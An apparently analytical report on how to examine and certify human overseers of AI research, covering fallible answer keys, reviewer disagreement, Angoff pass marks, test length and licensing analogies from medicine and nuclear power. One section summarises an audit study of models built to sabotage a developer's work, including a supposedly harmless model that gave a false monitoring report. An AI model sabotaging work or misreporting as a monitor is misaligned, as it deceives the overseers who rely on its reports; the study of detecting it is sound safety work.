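An examiner who plants an error in a report knows what she added but not what was already wrong with it. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is a serious problem. The researchers ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal, looking only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and calculations. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. In 24 to 36 percent of papers, depending on where they appeared, it flagged at least one mistake that might be substantive.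 The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263.

An examiner who used 20 published papers as her sound items might therefore have about six with a mistake of this kind. Fewer would have a flaw that changes the conclusion, because Bianchi and colleagues also counted mistakes as substantive if they could confuse a typical reader. Deciding which mistakes matter also takes judgment. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker classed 76 as potentially substantive and the human reviewers classed 86, but only 62 were in both groups.

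An examiner can test candidates on published claims that later turned out to be wrong. Nobody designed these mistakes for a test, and they were convincing enough to get past real reviewers. However, a candidate may have read the refutation, and an AI tutor very probably has. Alignment is also a young field, so it has few refuted claims. Those few are mistakes that someone was able to expose, so an examiner who relied on them could not test whether a candidate would notice the kinds that no experiment has exposed yet.

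#### Models with a built-in fault

An examiner can also build the fault into a model and ask people to find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe such a test at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not, then tried to tell them apart with a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit.

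An automated auditor put the five models through simulated tasks and produced a summary and average scores for each model. These exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher, who had two hours and did not know which model was which, then classified all five correctly. He was more than 97 percent sure about each saboteur and gave each of the other two models less than a 50 percent chance of being one. He found most of the evidence by reading the conversations that the auditor had scored as most worrying. The auditor's notes on individual conversations nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but for two of the saboteurs this information was lost when the auditor condensed thousands of conversations into one report.

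This would make a good exam item, because a candidate who read only the summaries would miss two saboteurs that the conversations could reveal. But the test covered only five models, and someone who tossed a coin for each would classify them all correctly one time in 32. The human researcher's success is also weak evidence of what a newly trained overseer would find, because he has the same role in Anthropic's real audits. The saboteurs made no effort to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect.

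The answer key is also less certain for the harmless models than for the saboteurs. The researcher found a conversation in which one of the harmless models, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. The builders knew they had not trained this model to sabotage, but they could not know everything else it might do. If candidates had to judge whether each model was safe to release, a candidate who flagged this one would have a good case. The examiner should therefore ask only whether the builders trained each model to sabotage.

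#### People who worked on the same question

Some judgments can't be checked against an experimental result, such as whether an agent chose a sensible design for a study. In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, researchers graded AI agents' work on questions from the researchers' own unpublished papers. Each grader had spent months on the problem, whereas an ordinary reviewer may have only a few hours.

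One of the two questions was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the agents' papers scored 2 and 1. The reviewers rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The reviewer of the second paper objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found they failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

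The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could have influenced the scores. An examiner who used these scores as an answer key might mark a candidate wrong for accepting a good approach that a reviewer disliked. Each paper also received only one score, so she couldn't tell how closely a second expert would have agreed.

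The AI reviews provide a partial check on this bias. The agents had an AI reviewer grade their final drafts, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. For example, both said that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied in the persona paper, and that the other paper's negative conclusion was too broad. Since the AI reviewer made these criticisms without an approach of its own to defend, the experts were probably not just defending theirs. But a reviewer that lists dozens of complaints will match some of anyone else's. The AI reviewer listed the faults the experts considered most damaging among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. This also supports asking each candidate for one main objection instead of a list.

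### How far experts agree

If experts have to write the answer key for some questions, it matters how often another group of experts would write the same key. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a larger sample, as they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

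| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| One committee accepted, the other rejected | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | about half |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. An examination could use one 2021 committee's decisions as the answer key and treat the other committee as the candidate, counting each rejection as a flag. The candidate rejected 580 of the 676 papers that the key marked for rejection, including those withdrawn after the first reviews, a hit rate of 86 percent. But it also rejected 107 of the 206 papers that the key marked as acceptable, a false-alarm rate of 52 percent. An examiner would probably fail the candidate, even though both committees came from the same pool of reviewers.

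These figures exaggerate how much experts disagree about flaws, because a conference also rejects papers for being unoriginal or uninteresting. Many of the papers were also borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the papers on which the committees had split, and received feedback on 99 of them. The reviewer said that the paper could have gone either way in 48 percent of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45 percent, and thought that the other committee had been right in 7 percent.

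Some of the disagreements, however, were about soundness. In several cases one committee had found a wrong proof or a faulty method that the other had missed. An examiner can deal with such cases by having experts judge each report separately and then show one another what they found. Cases where experts see the same flaw but disagree about its importance are harder. This happened with two papers, where the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was "fatal". The examiner could drop these items, but the exam would then consist mainly of questions on which experts agree, and would cover less of the fuzzy work it was meant to test. She could instead keep them and give credit for either verdict, provided that the candidate identifies the flaw and gives a good reason for the verdict. She could then test whether the candidate sees the problem, without having to assume that anyone knows the right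 verdict.

### What a fallible key measures

Even if the key is sometimes wrong, candidates' scores can still say something about their judgment. Suppose that the experts' key is right on a share *k* of reports and a candidate on a share *c*, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the candidate agrees with the key when both are right and when both are wrong, so the expected score is

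*kc* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *c*)

With a key that is right 80 percent of the time, four candidates would score as follows:

| Candidate | Really right | Marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 80% |
| Few mistakes, unrelated to the experts' | 90% | 74% |
| More mistakes, unrelated to the experts' | 70% | 62% |
| Shares every opinion of the experts | 80% | 100% |

The examination ranks the first three candidates correctly, though it understates how good they are. Any key that is right more than half the time would do the same. The candidate who shares the experts' opinions scores highest, even though two other candidates are right more often. With a pass mark of 85 percent, she would be the only one to pass.

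The third premise of the argument is therefore true of only some candidates. A candidate whose training was independent of the experts who wrote the key can earn a meaningful score even if the key contains errors. A candidate who took a course designed by those experts, or learned from an AI trained to imitate them, may only be repeating their opinions, so different experts should write the key and design the course, although a small field may not have enough experts for both.

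The examiner can get some idea of *k* from how often experts disagree. If two experts give opposite verdicts on 23 percent of reports, one of them is wrong each time, so on average they can be right at most 88.5 percent of the time. They could be right much less often, because they may share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. The field gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. In 1880, a panel of leading physicists would have agreed almost unanimously that the aether existed, and an examiner relying on them would have marked down a candidate who correctly doubted it.

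### When to trust an expert's intuition

An examiner who needs experts for part of the key can at least choose them well. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to discover where they disagreed and found that they mostly didn't. They conclude that people develop reliable intuitions under two conditions:

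- Their surroundings are regular enough that there are dependable signs of what is going on or what will happen next.
- They have enough opportunity to learn these signs, through long practice with feedback that is prompt and clear.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, though they could not at first explain how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't meet both conditions, and in a long-running study by Philip Tetlock they did no better than people who read newspapers. According to Kahneman and Klein, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because right and wrong intuitions feel the same.

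Different parts of an overseer's work meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Task | Dependable signs? | When does the reviewer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug in an experiment's code | Yes | Within minutes or hours |
| Predicting whether a method will work on another model | Some | Within days or weeks, if someone tries it |
| Judging whether a model recognized a test | Some, but they may change with each new model | Only if someone runs a further experiment |
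| Judging whether a more powerful model will be safe in use | Unknown | After months or years, or too late |

This classification is an inference from the two conditions, and nobody has measured how good alignment researchers' intuitions are at each task. It suggests that an examiner can rely on an experienced researcher's sense that some code is wrong, but should ask for an argument or an experiment when the same person finds a safety case convincing. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise and regard it as normal. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging "hard" data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A researcher's excellent record with experiments is therefore weak evidence that she should write the answer key for questions about safety cases.

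Prompt feedback can also teach people the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth about an early twentieth-century physician known for predicting which patients would get typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease. An overseer could be misled in a similar way. If she accepts reports on a model's honesty and her only feedback comes from tests the model can recognize, every new test will confirm her verdict. An AI tutor that marks practice reports within seconds provides the prompt, clear feedback that skill requires, but if its marks are wrong, trainees will become confident in its mistakes.

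Kahneman and Klein wrote about judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. An overseer with two hours for a report can improve on such judgments by recalculating figures and listing other explanations. An expert's careful argument about a safety case may therefore be a reasonable basis for an answer key, even if her first impression isn't, as long as other people can check the steps. The examiner should record the argument with the verdict so that candidates can challenge it.

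### If an AI writes or marks the examination

A developer with too few experts will be tempted to let an AI write the examination, mark it, or both. No one seems to have published a test of this for overseers, but there are good reasons to expect problems if the AI also decides which answers are right.

Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to contain more correlated errors than human research, because agents share data, training methods and often the same underlying model. The same problem can arise in an exam if an AI replaces fallible experts in deciding the right answers. If the AI never considers whether a model could see a folder's name, it may record a report with that flaw as sound. A candidate who learned from a similar AI will then get full marks for accepting the report, while one who notices the flaw will be marked as raising a false alarm.

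An AI can help screen reports before the examiner uses them as sound items, but it will miss some flaws. Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 mistakes in papers they had helped write, and their checker found 60 percent of them. Suppose an examiner has 100 reports, 30 of which contain one flaw each. A checker that finds 60 percent of the flaws lets 12 flawed reports through. Even if it wrongly rejects none of the 70 sound reports, about 15 percent of the remaining 82 are flawed. People would have to examine those 82 too, particularly any that several good candidates flagged for the same reason.

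AI marking has similar problems. In the project by Kirgis and colleagues, one reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that the other AI reviewers criticized heavily. The agents' own reviewer mostly chose "weak reject" for work that the human experts rejected outright. It never accepted a draft, but both final papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether it recognized poor work or would have rejected any draft. Before using an AI marker, an examiner should test it on good and bad answers, including correct answers in clumsy prose and wrong ones that sound expert.

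It is safer to have an AI compare answers with a key that people or experiments have already established. It is fairly clear whether a candidate mentioned the folder name and explained why it matters, and people can re-mark a sample to see how often the AI gets it wrong. If a candidate raises an objection that isn't in the key, the AI should pass it to a human examiner, since the candidate may have found a flaw that everyone else missed. An AI could also draft a hundred variants of the report on deception, as long as the examiner runs the models to find out which variants reach a false conclusion.

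## Pass marks, test length and what licensing examinations predict

An examiner with an answer key can count how many flawed reports a candidate flagged, but she must still decide how many are enough to pass. The National Council on Measurement in Education, an American association of testing specialists, quotes the profession's standard for licensing tests in its training material, *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025). Under that standard, the pass mark should depend on the knowledge and skill that acceptable work requires, and nobody should adjust it to control how many people pass. A developer short of overseers would be tempted to lower the mark so that more candidates pass.

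### The Angoff method

The most common way to turn "acceptable work" into a number comes from a footnote in Angoff's *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984), which first appeared in 1971 as a chapter of a testing handbook. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, examiners use it for the first part of the American medical licensing examination and for British tests of foreign doctors. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, describes the basic procedure:

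1. Each judge imagines 100 candidates who would only just meet the standard.
2. Working alone, the judge estimates how many of the 100 would get each item right.
3. Adding up these estimates, as fractions, gives that judge's pass mark.
4. The average of the judges' marks is the pass mark for the test.

Here are invented estimates from three judges for five flawed reports. The first three are versions of the report on deception:

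| Flaw | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test conversation opens with "This is an evaluation" | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| The folder name appears in a sample conversation | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| The folder name appears only in the code | 55 | 40 | 20 |
| A lie detector was tried only on lies about geography | 80 | 70 | 55 |
| A safety check was too small to detect a ten-point drop | 70 | 65 | 40 |
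| Judge's pass mark, out of 5 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

The average is 3.17 out of 5, or 63 percent. On an examination with 40 flawed reports of the same average difficulty, a candidate would have to flag 26 to pass. Judge 1 alone would have required 30, and Judge 3 only 20.

Real judges disagree by about as much. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten teachers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates set the pass mark for a 120-question test. The strictest teacher's estimates averaged 81 percent, the most lenient teacher's 59 percent, and the whole panel's 69 percent.

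### What the method presupposes about the judges

The judges need to agree on what a barely competent candidate is like and know how such a person would do on each item. The teachers in the study by Kassab and colleagues were well placed to know this. They had all taught the course for at least two years, had two hours of training in the method, and had seen the students' earlier grades. Even so, their estimates correlated at only 0.44 with the share of students who actually got each question right.

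Judges of overseers would have less experience to draw on than medical teachers, who have met many weak students. Nobody has watched 100 barely competent overseers at work. Judges also usually see the answers, and a clue in a folder name looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. If every judge underestimates how hard the flaw is to find, averaging their estimates will not correct the error.

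A larger panel helps average out disagreements that go in different directions. Kassab and colleagues estimated that the panel's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise from 0.53 with four judges to 0.85 with twenty. There may not be twenty suitable alignment experts available, and the existing ones often disagree about what counts as a serious flaw.

Organizers often hold a discussion between rounds of estimates, or show the judges how real candidates did on each item. Both bring the judges' estimates closer together, but Ricker points out that agreement that comes from the procedure may no longer reflect what the judges think a candidate should be able to do.

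Some critics reject the method altogether. In 1993 the National Academy of Education called the procedure for setting standards on a national American school test "fundamentally flawed", as Viadero (1993) reported in *Yet Another Report Assails NAEP Assessment Methods*. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* says the method's central task, estimating how a minimally acceptable person would do on each item, is practically impossible. However, Ricker cites research in which panels gave similar estimates for the same items in two different years. That shows the method is stable, but the estimates could be wrong in both years.

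An AI could supply the estimates cheaply. Kassab and colleagues gave five language models the same information as the teachers, and the models' average pass mark was 68.9 percent, compared with the teachers' 69.1. The models also agreed with one another more than the teachers did, and their estimates correlated somewhat better with real difficulty (0.55). But models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They might also be worse at predicting how hard a research flaw is for people to find than how hard a textbook question is.

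Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, propose that judges decide what is important enough that every candidate must achieve it, rather than what a borderline group would probably achieve. This suits certifying overseers better, because experts who can't predict how many novices would notice the folder name may still be able to say whether someone who misses it should be approving research on deception.

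The examiner can also check the pass mark against people whose ability she already knows. ETS's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* lists several methods, including the contrasting groups method. In this method, one group already judged competent and another judged not competent take the same test, and the examiner looks for the mark that best separates them. The competent group could be overseers whose accepted reports have held up in reruns, although a developer would have very few of them at first.

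Whatever the method, the examiner has to choose between risking more false passes and risking more false failures. Kassab and colleagues lowered the pass mark by one standard error of measurement, a typical amount by which luck moves a score, which was about 4.5 percentage points on their figures. This protects students who deserve to pass, but for overseers a false pass is usually the more dangerous mistake. Ricker suggests retesting people who score in a band around the pass mark, though she doubts this would often be feasible.

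### The value of a pass

Even a well-chosen pass mark is not worth much if the test is short. Suppose that 30 percent of trainees are strong and find 80 percent of flaws, while the other 70 percent are weak and find 50 percent. If a trainee with hit rate *h* reviews *n* flawed reports, the chance of flagging at least *m* of them is

sum, for *k* from *m* to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *h*^*k* × (1 − *h*)^(*n* − *k*)

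where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reports out of *n*. With 10 flawed reports and a pass mark of 7, a strong trainee passes 88 percent of the time and a weak one 17 percent. Out of 100 trainees, about 26 strong and 12 weak ones therefore pass, so only 69 percent of those who pass are strong. Longer tests with the same 70 percent pass mark do better:

| Flawed reports | Pass mark | Strong trainees who pass, of 30 | Weak trainees who pass, of 70 | Share of passes that are strong |
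|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 26.4 | 12.0 | 69% |
| 20 | 14 | 27.4 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 40 | 28 | 28.7 | 0.6 | 98% |

The examiner could instead keep the 10 reports and raise the pass mark to 8. Then 84 percent of those who pass are strong, but about a third of the strong trainees fail.

Even on the long test, the disagreement among the judges on the invented Angoff panel makes a large difference to who passes. At Judge 3's mark of 20 out of 40, more than half of the weak trainees pass, and only 43 percent of those who pass are strong. At the panel's mark of 26, strong trainees make up 91 percent of those who pass. At Judge 1's mark of 30, they make up almost 100 percent, but about five of the 30 strong trainees fail.

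#### Sound reports and reviewing hours

These figures cover only hits, so the examination also needs sound reports to measure false alarms. The examiner could include 40 sound reports and allow no more than 8 false alarms. A candidate with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would stay within that limit 98 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 30 percent would do so only 11 percent of the time. With 10 sound reports and a limit of 2 false alarms, the candidate with the 30 percent rate would stay within the limit 38 percent of the time.

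The full examination now has 80 reports. At two hours each, it takes 160 hours, or four working weeks, which could be as long as the course itself. The short version, with 10 flawed and 10 sound reports, takes one week. For 100 trainees, the full examination takes 16,000 hours in total and the short version takes 4,000. The examiner also has to prepare four times as many reports for the full examination.

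Splitting the examination would save some of this time. Everyone could take the short version, and only those who flagged at least 6 of the 10 flawed reports would review the other 60 reports. About 55 of the 100 trainees would continue, and the total would fall to roughly 10,600 hours. On average, this would eliminate one strong trainee out of 30.

#### If the assumptions are wrong

The value of a pass also depends on how many trainees were strong to begin with:

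| Strong trainees before the test | Strong among those who pass with 10 flawed reports | Strong among those who pass with 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 93% |
| 30% | 69% | 98% |
| 50% | 84% | 99% |

If a rushed course produced only 10 percent strong trainees, nearly two-thirds of the people who passed the short test would be weak. The longer test is much less sensitive to the share of strong trainees. That is a good reason to use it, because nobody will know that share when the first group arrives.

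Dividing trainees into two groups is also a simplification. A trainee who really finds 65 percent of flaws would pass the 40-report test about three times in ten, and one who finds 70 percent would pass slightly more than half the time. No test of practical length can reliably sort people this close to the pass mark.

The calculation also assumes that each report is a separate test of ability. Suppose the examiner writes 10 flaws and has an AI draft four versions of each. If candidates always catch either all four versions of a flaw or none, the 40 reports are no more informative than 10 would be. Flagging 28 of 40 is then the same as catching 7 flaws of 10, and the share of strong candidates among those who pass falls from 98 percent back to 69 percent.

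### Examination scores and patient deaths

A long test can reliably show that someone is good at the test, but the score may not predict how well they will do the job. The best evidence from licensing on whether it does, known as predictive validity, comes from medicine.

*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) covers 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania. The 2,525 attending doctors had all trained abroad and taken the clinical knowledge part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 4 percent lower risk of death, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and for features of the doctors and hospitals.

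Later work extends this to doctors trained in the United States. Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues (2024), in *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes*, analyzed 196,881 hospital stays for five common conditions and found that patients' odds of dying were 5.5 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in their doctor's exam score. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed the same data, accounting for which patients shared a doctor or a hospital, and put the reduction at 6 percent, with a margin of error from 1 to 11 percent. About 2.7 percent of the patients in this analysis died, so the reduction amounts to between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

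However, the scores are little help in judging any particular doctor. Abulela and colleagues attribute only about 5 percent of the variation in patients' risk of death to differences between doctors, and 12 percent to differences between hospitals. When they added examination scores to their model, their estimate of how much doctors differ stayed the same to two decimal places. The scores may predict more than this suggests, because people who failed the examination never became doctors and so were not in the data. Anyone trying to validate a certificate for overseers would have the same problem.

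#### Examinations compared with supervisors' ratings

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared a certification examination with the ratings that supervisors give doctors at the end of their hospital training. The study covered 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients under 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors, and compared doctors within the same hospital.

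| | Difference in deaths within 7 days | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter of examination scores, compared with bottom quarter | 8.0% lower | 3.1% to 13.0% lower |
| High supervisors' rating, compared with low | 2.7% higher | 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher |

Since 3.5 percent of all patients died within a week, an 8 percent relative difference is about 3 deaths per 1,000 stays. The relative difference after 30 days was smaller, at 3.5 percent. High ratings were not significantly associated with any of the outcomes.

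This supports the earlier argument that a manager should not rely on impressions when choosing overseers. But in Callaham's study, journal reviewers whom editors rated highly did find more flaws. Those editors had been reading the reviewers' work, so a manager's rating may be more informative if she has examined the overseer's reasons for flagging or accepting reports.

#### The limits of these studies

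All this evidence is observational. Nobody assigned patients to doctors at random, so doctors with high scores may have had healthier patients or better colleagues in ways the researchers could not measure. Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital, which removes only some of this problem. Many of the researchers also have an interest in the result. Abulela and colleagues did their study within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to the USMLE data. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which sets the examination he studied, as ABIM's *Certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths* notes.

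A test can help an employer choose people even if the knowledge it measures doesn't cause good work. If people with high scores also tend to be careful, and carefulness is what saves patients, the score is still useful for selection. It stops being useful when candidates can raise their scores without acquiring the traits that usually accompany high scores, for example by having an AI tutor drill them in typical exam flaws. And if doctors with high scores have better results only because they get easier patients, the scores don't predict good work.

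Good results on other tests are weaker evidence. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reports that, in family medicine, USMLE scores predicted later examination scores but not supervisors' ratings. An overseer's score could likewise predict how well she does on the next set of planted errors and little else. However, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links weak results in British postgraduate examinations with later sanctions, which is some evidence of a link with misconduct.

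None of these findings shows where the pass mark should be. Abulela and colleagues deliberately treated scores as continuous and did not look for a threshold. Their results support the view that higher scores are better, but an examiner would still have to decide what score is high enough to pass.

A developer could not copy these studies. The effect was only just distinguishable from zero even with nearly 151,000 patients and 1,744 doctors, and a developer might have 50 overseers and no count of disasters to compare them by. It would have to use a more direct outcome, such as the share of errors planted in ordinary work that each overseer catches. It should also collect that evidence on some people who narrowly failed, by letting them review reports alongside a certified overseer whose verdict counts. Otherwise it can't learn whether they would have done worse than the people who passed.

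### How the United States licenses reactor operators

Nuclear power is closer to an overseer's work than most of medicine is, because the accidents that matter most are too rare to show whether an operator is competent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore tests operators on staged faults. NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* describes an examination with three main elements:

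- In the written paper, candidates need 80 percent overall, and the NRC doesn't round marks up. A reactor operator has six hours. A senior operator, who directs others, also answers 25 harder questions in another three hours and needs at least 70 percent on those.
- In the walk-through, an examiner has the candidate perform individual tasks in the control room and elsewhere in the plant.
- In the simulator test, the candidate deals with a sequence of faults in a simulated control room.

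Candidates must pass every part, so a high mark on the written paper can't compensate for a bad performance in the simulator. The same rule would matter for overseers. Candidate A, one of the two invented candidates, had a hit rate of 75 percent when she reviewed reports alone, 95 percent with sound advice and 25 percent with wrong advice. Her average is 65 percent, but an examiner who required at least 50 percent in each part would fail her for following wrong advice. The rule also fails more good candidates, because someone with a 90 percent chance of passing each of three unrelated parts has only a 73 percent chance of passing all three.

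The NRC marks some actions in the simulator as critical tasks, and its examiners must agree in advance exactly what counts as failing one. The standards give "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump" as an example of a bad criterion, because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. A rule that an overseer must "consider whether the model recognized the test" has the same flaw, because one vague remark would satisfy it. A better rule would require the overseer to name the clue, or to request a repeat without it, before accepting the report.

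Federal rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Re-applications*, require people who fail to wait two months before a second application and six months after a second denial before a third. They must also describe their extra training. Retakes undermine a short test if trainees don't improve between attempts. A weak trainee from the earlier calculation has a 17 percent chance of passing the 10-report test once, but a 43 percent chance of passing at least one of three attempts. On the 40-report test, the chance over three attempts is about 2.5 percent.

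#### Keeping the license

Passing the examination isn't enough to keep a license. The rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, require several things of an operator:

- To stay active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to duty.
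- Operators follow a continuous training program in cycles of no more than two years. They take an operating test every year and must also pass a comprehensive written examination, which the NRC describes as biennial.
- The license covers only one facility. It expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves.

The training covers events that operators may never face at work. Every year, they practice responding to a loss of coolant, usually on a simulator, and controlling the steam generators or their water supply by hand. Every two years, they practice for the failure of an automatic control system. The equivalent for an overseer would be to regularly practice reviewing without AI, and to review reports containing rare kinds of flaws.

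An examiner of overseers can borrow mainly the structure of the NRC's program. A reactor's designers know how its coolant behaves, so a simulator can reproduce faults that have never happened at that plant, but nobody can build a comparable simulator for an AI system that doesn't exist yet. The NRC's documents also describe how to test operators, but they aren't evidence that the scores predict what operators do in an accident.

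### When an overseer's pass should expire

The two-year cycle for reactor operators would probably be too long for overseers, but there is no measured rate of decline to use in calculating a better one. The effect of training on the *BMJ*'s reviewers was no longer statistically significant after about six months. The doctors whose unaided colonoscopies got worse after AI was introduced had been practicing all along, so regular work with an AI assistant may not preserve the skills a certificate is supposed to confirm.

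The right interval depends heavily on the missing figure. Suppose that each month a certified overseer has some chance of slipping from a hit rate of 80 percent to one of 50 percent, and does not recover:

| Monthly chance of slipping | Slipped after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 3% | 17% | 31% | 52% |

If the developer tolerates one overseer in five being below standard, it could wait nearly two years in the first case but only about seven months in the second. Six months would be a cautious choice until the developer has its own data.

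Re-examination can be shorter than the original test because most of the overseers taking it are still strong. If 20 percent of certified overseers are no longer strong, 95 percent of those who pass a test with 10 flawed reports and a pass mark of 7 will be strong. Among new trainees who passed the same test, the figure was only 69 percent. The test would also fail about one in eight of the overseers who are still strong, so anyone who fails should get a second, longer set of reports before losing the certificate.

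A pass may also need to expire because AI changes. If new agents make flaws that are harder to find, an overseer's hit rate falls even if her skill hasn't changed. A fixed expiry date can't account for this, because the developer may replace its agents the week after she passes. The rule that limits a reactor operator's license to one plant suggests a better approach. An overseer's certificate could name the agents whose work she has shown she can judge, the assistant she used and the kinds of research covered. When the developer replaces one of the named systems, she would take a short supplementary test on reports by the new one.

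Those reports would take time to prepare, since someone has to discover what mistakes the new agents make. Until then, the developer could have overseers work under someone else's direction, as operators do when they return after a long absence. But nobody has experience with the new system, so rerunning the experiments would be more reassuring than adding a second overseer.

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) offers certified doctors an alternative to occasional large examinations, a continuing test called the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA). ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) describes a study of more than 260,000 hospital stays, in which patients were less likely to die or return to the hospital if their doctors had done well on the test. The Almanac, a publication on doctors' continuing education,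 reports an 8 percent difference in deaths within a week between patients of the top and bottom quarters of doctors. The study has the same weaknesses as the others, but it suggests that scores from continuing assessment can be informative too.

A developer could keep testing overseers by planting errors in their ordinary work. Each overseer's results would accumulate too slowly to show that their performance had declined, but pooled results would reveal a change in the agents much sooner. If 50 overseers each got one test report a week and half the reports were flawed, the developer would have about 100 flawed test reports in four weeks. If those flaws came from the new agents' mistakes and the share that overseers caught fell from 80 to 60 percent, the developer could be fairly sure that the new flaws were harder to find, and could retest everyone without waiting for their certificates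 to run out.

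## Who could issue the certificate

A developer can test its overseers by planting errors in their ordinary work, because its agents write the reports and its staff control the queue. But it also needs those overseers to pass, and their verdicts help decide whether it can release its next model. An outside examiner would be under less pressure but would have to ask the developer for nearly everything needed for the examination.

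### Four possible issuers

An issuer needs access to real research, freedom from any interest in the result, and the competence to set the test. None of the likely issuers has all three. The ratings below are a judgment, since nobody is known to have issued a certificate of this kind:

| Issuer | Access to real research | Freedom from interest | Competence to set the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full | Low, because it needs overseers and wants to release models | High, though its experts may share its assumptions |
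| A professional body | Whatever developers agree to share | Moderate, because many members would work for developers | High if enough experts join |
| An organization that the state designates | Whatever its contract with the developer allows | Moderate, because the developer usually pays | Depends on whom it hires |
| A government institute | By agreement, or by legal power to demand documents | High toward the developer, lower toward politicians | Depends on whether it can keep experts |

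The developer has much more access than an outsider. The answer key for the report on deception came from running the model with both folder names, which an outsider who has only the written report can't do. The developer also has the logs of which practice reports the AI tutor showed each candidate. But the developer has an interest in the result, which could bias its decisions even without fraud. When several candidates miss the same flaw, someone has to decide whether the item was unfair, and a developer short of overseers will be inclined to drop the item.

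A professional body, like the boards that certify doctors, could collect reports from several developers, so that candidates couldn't pass by learning one company's habits. But alignment is a small field, and the people who write the test may work alongside the candidates or have designed their course. A profession can also gain from keeping its numbers low, since scarce overseers can charge more, and that would push the body toward failing capable people.

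A state-designated organization would probably depend on fees. If developers choose and pay the examiner, one that fails many candidates may lose the contract to a more lenient rival. AI companies already hire model evaluators this way. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new laws on AI auditors, pointed out the conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

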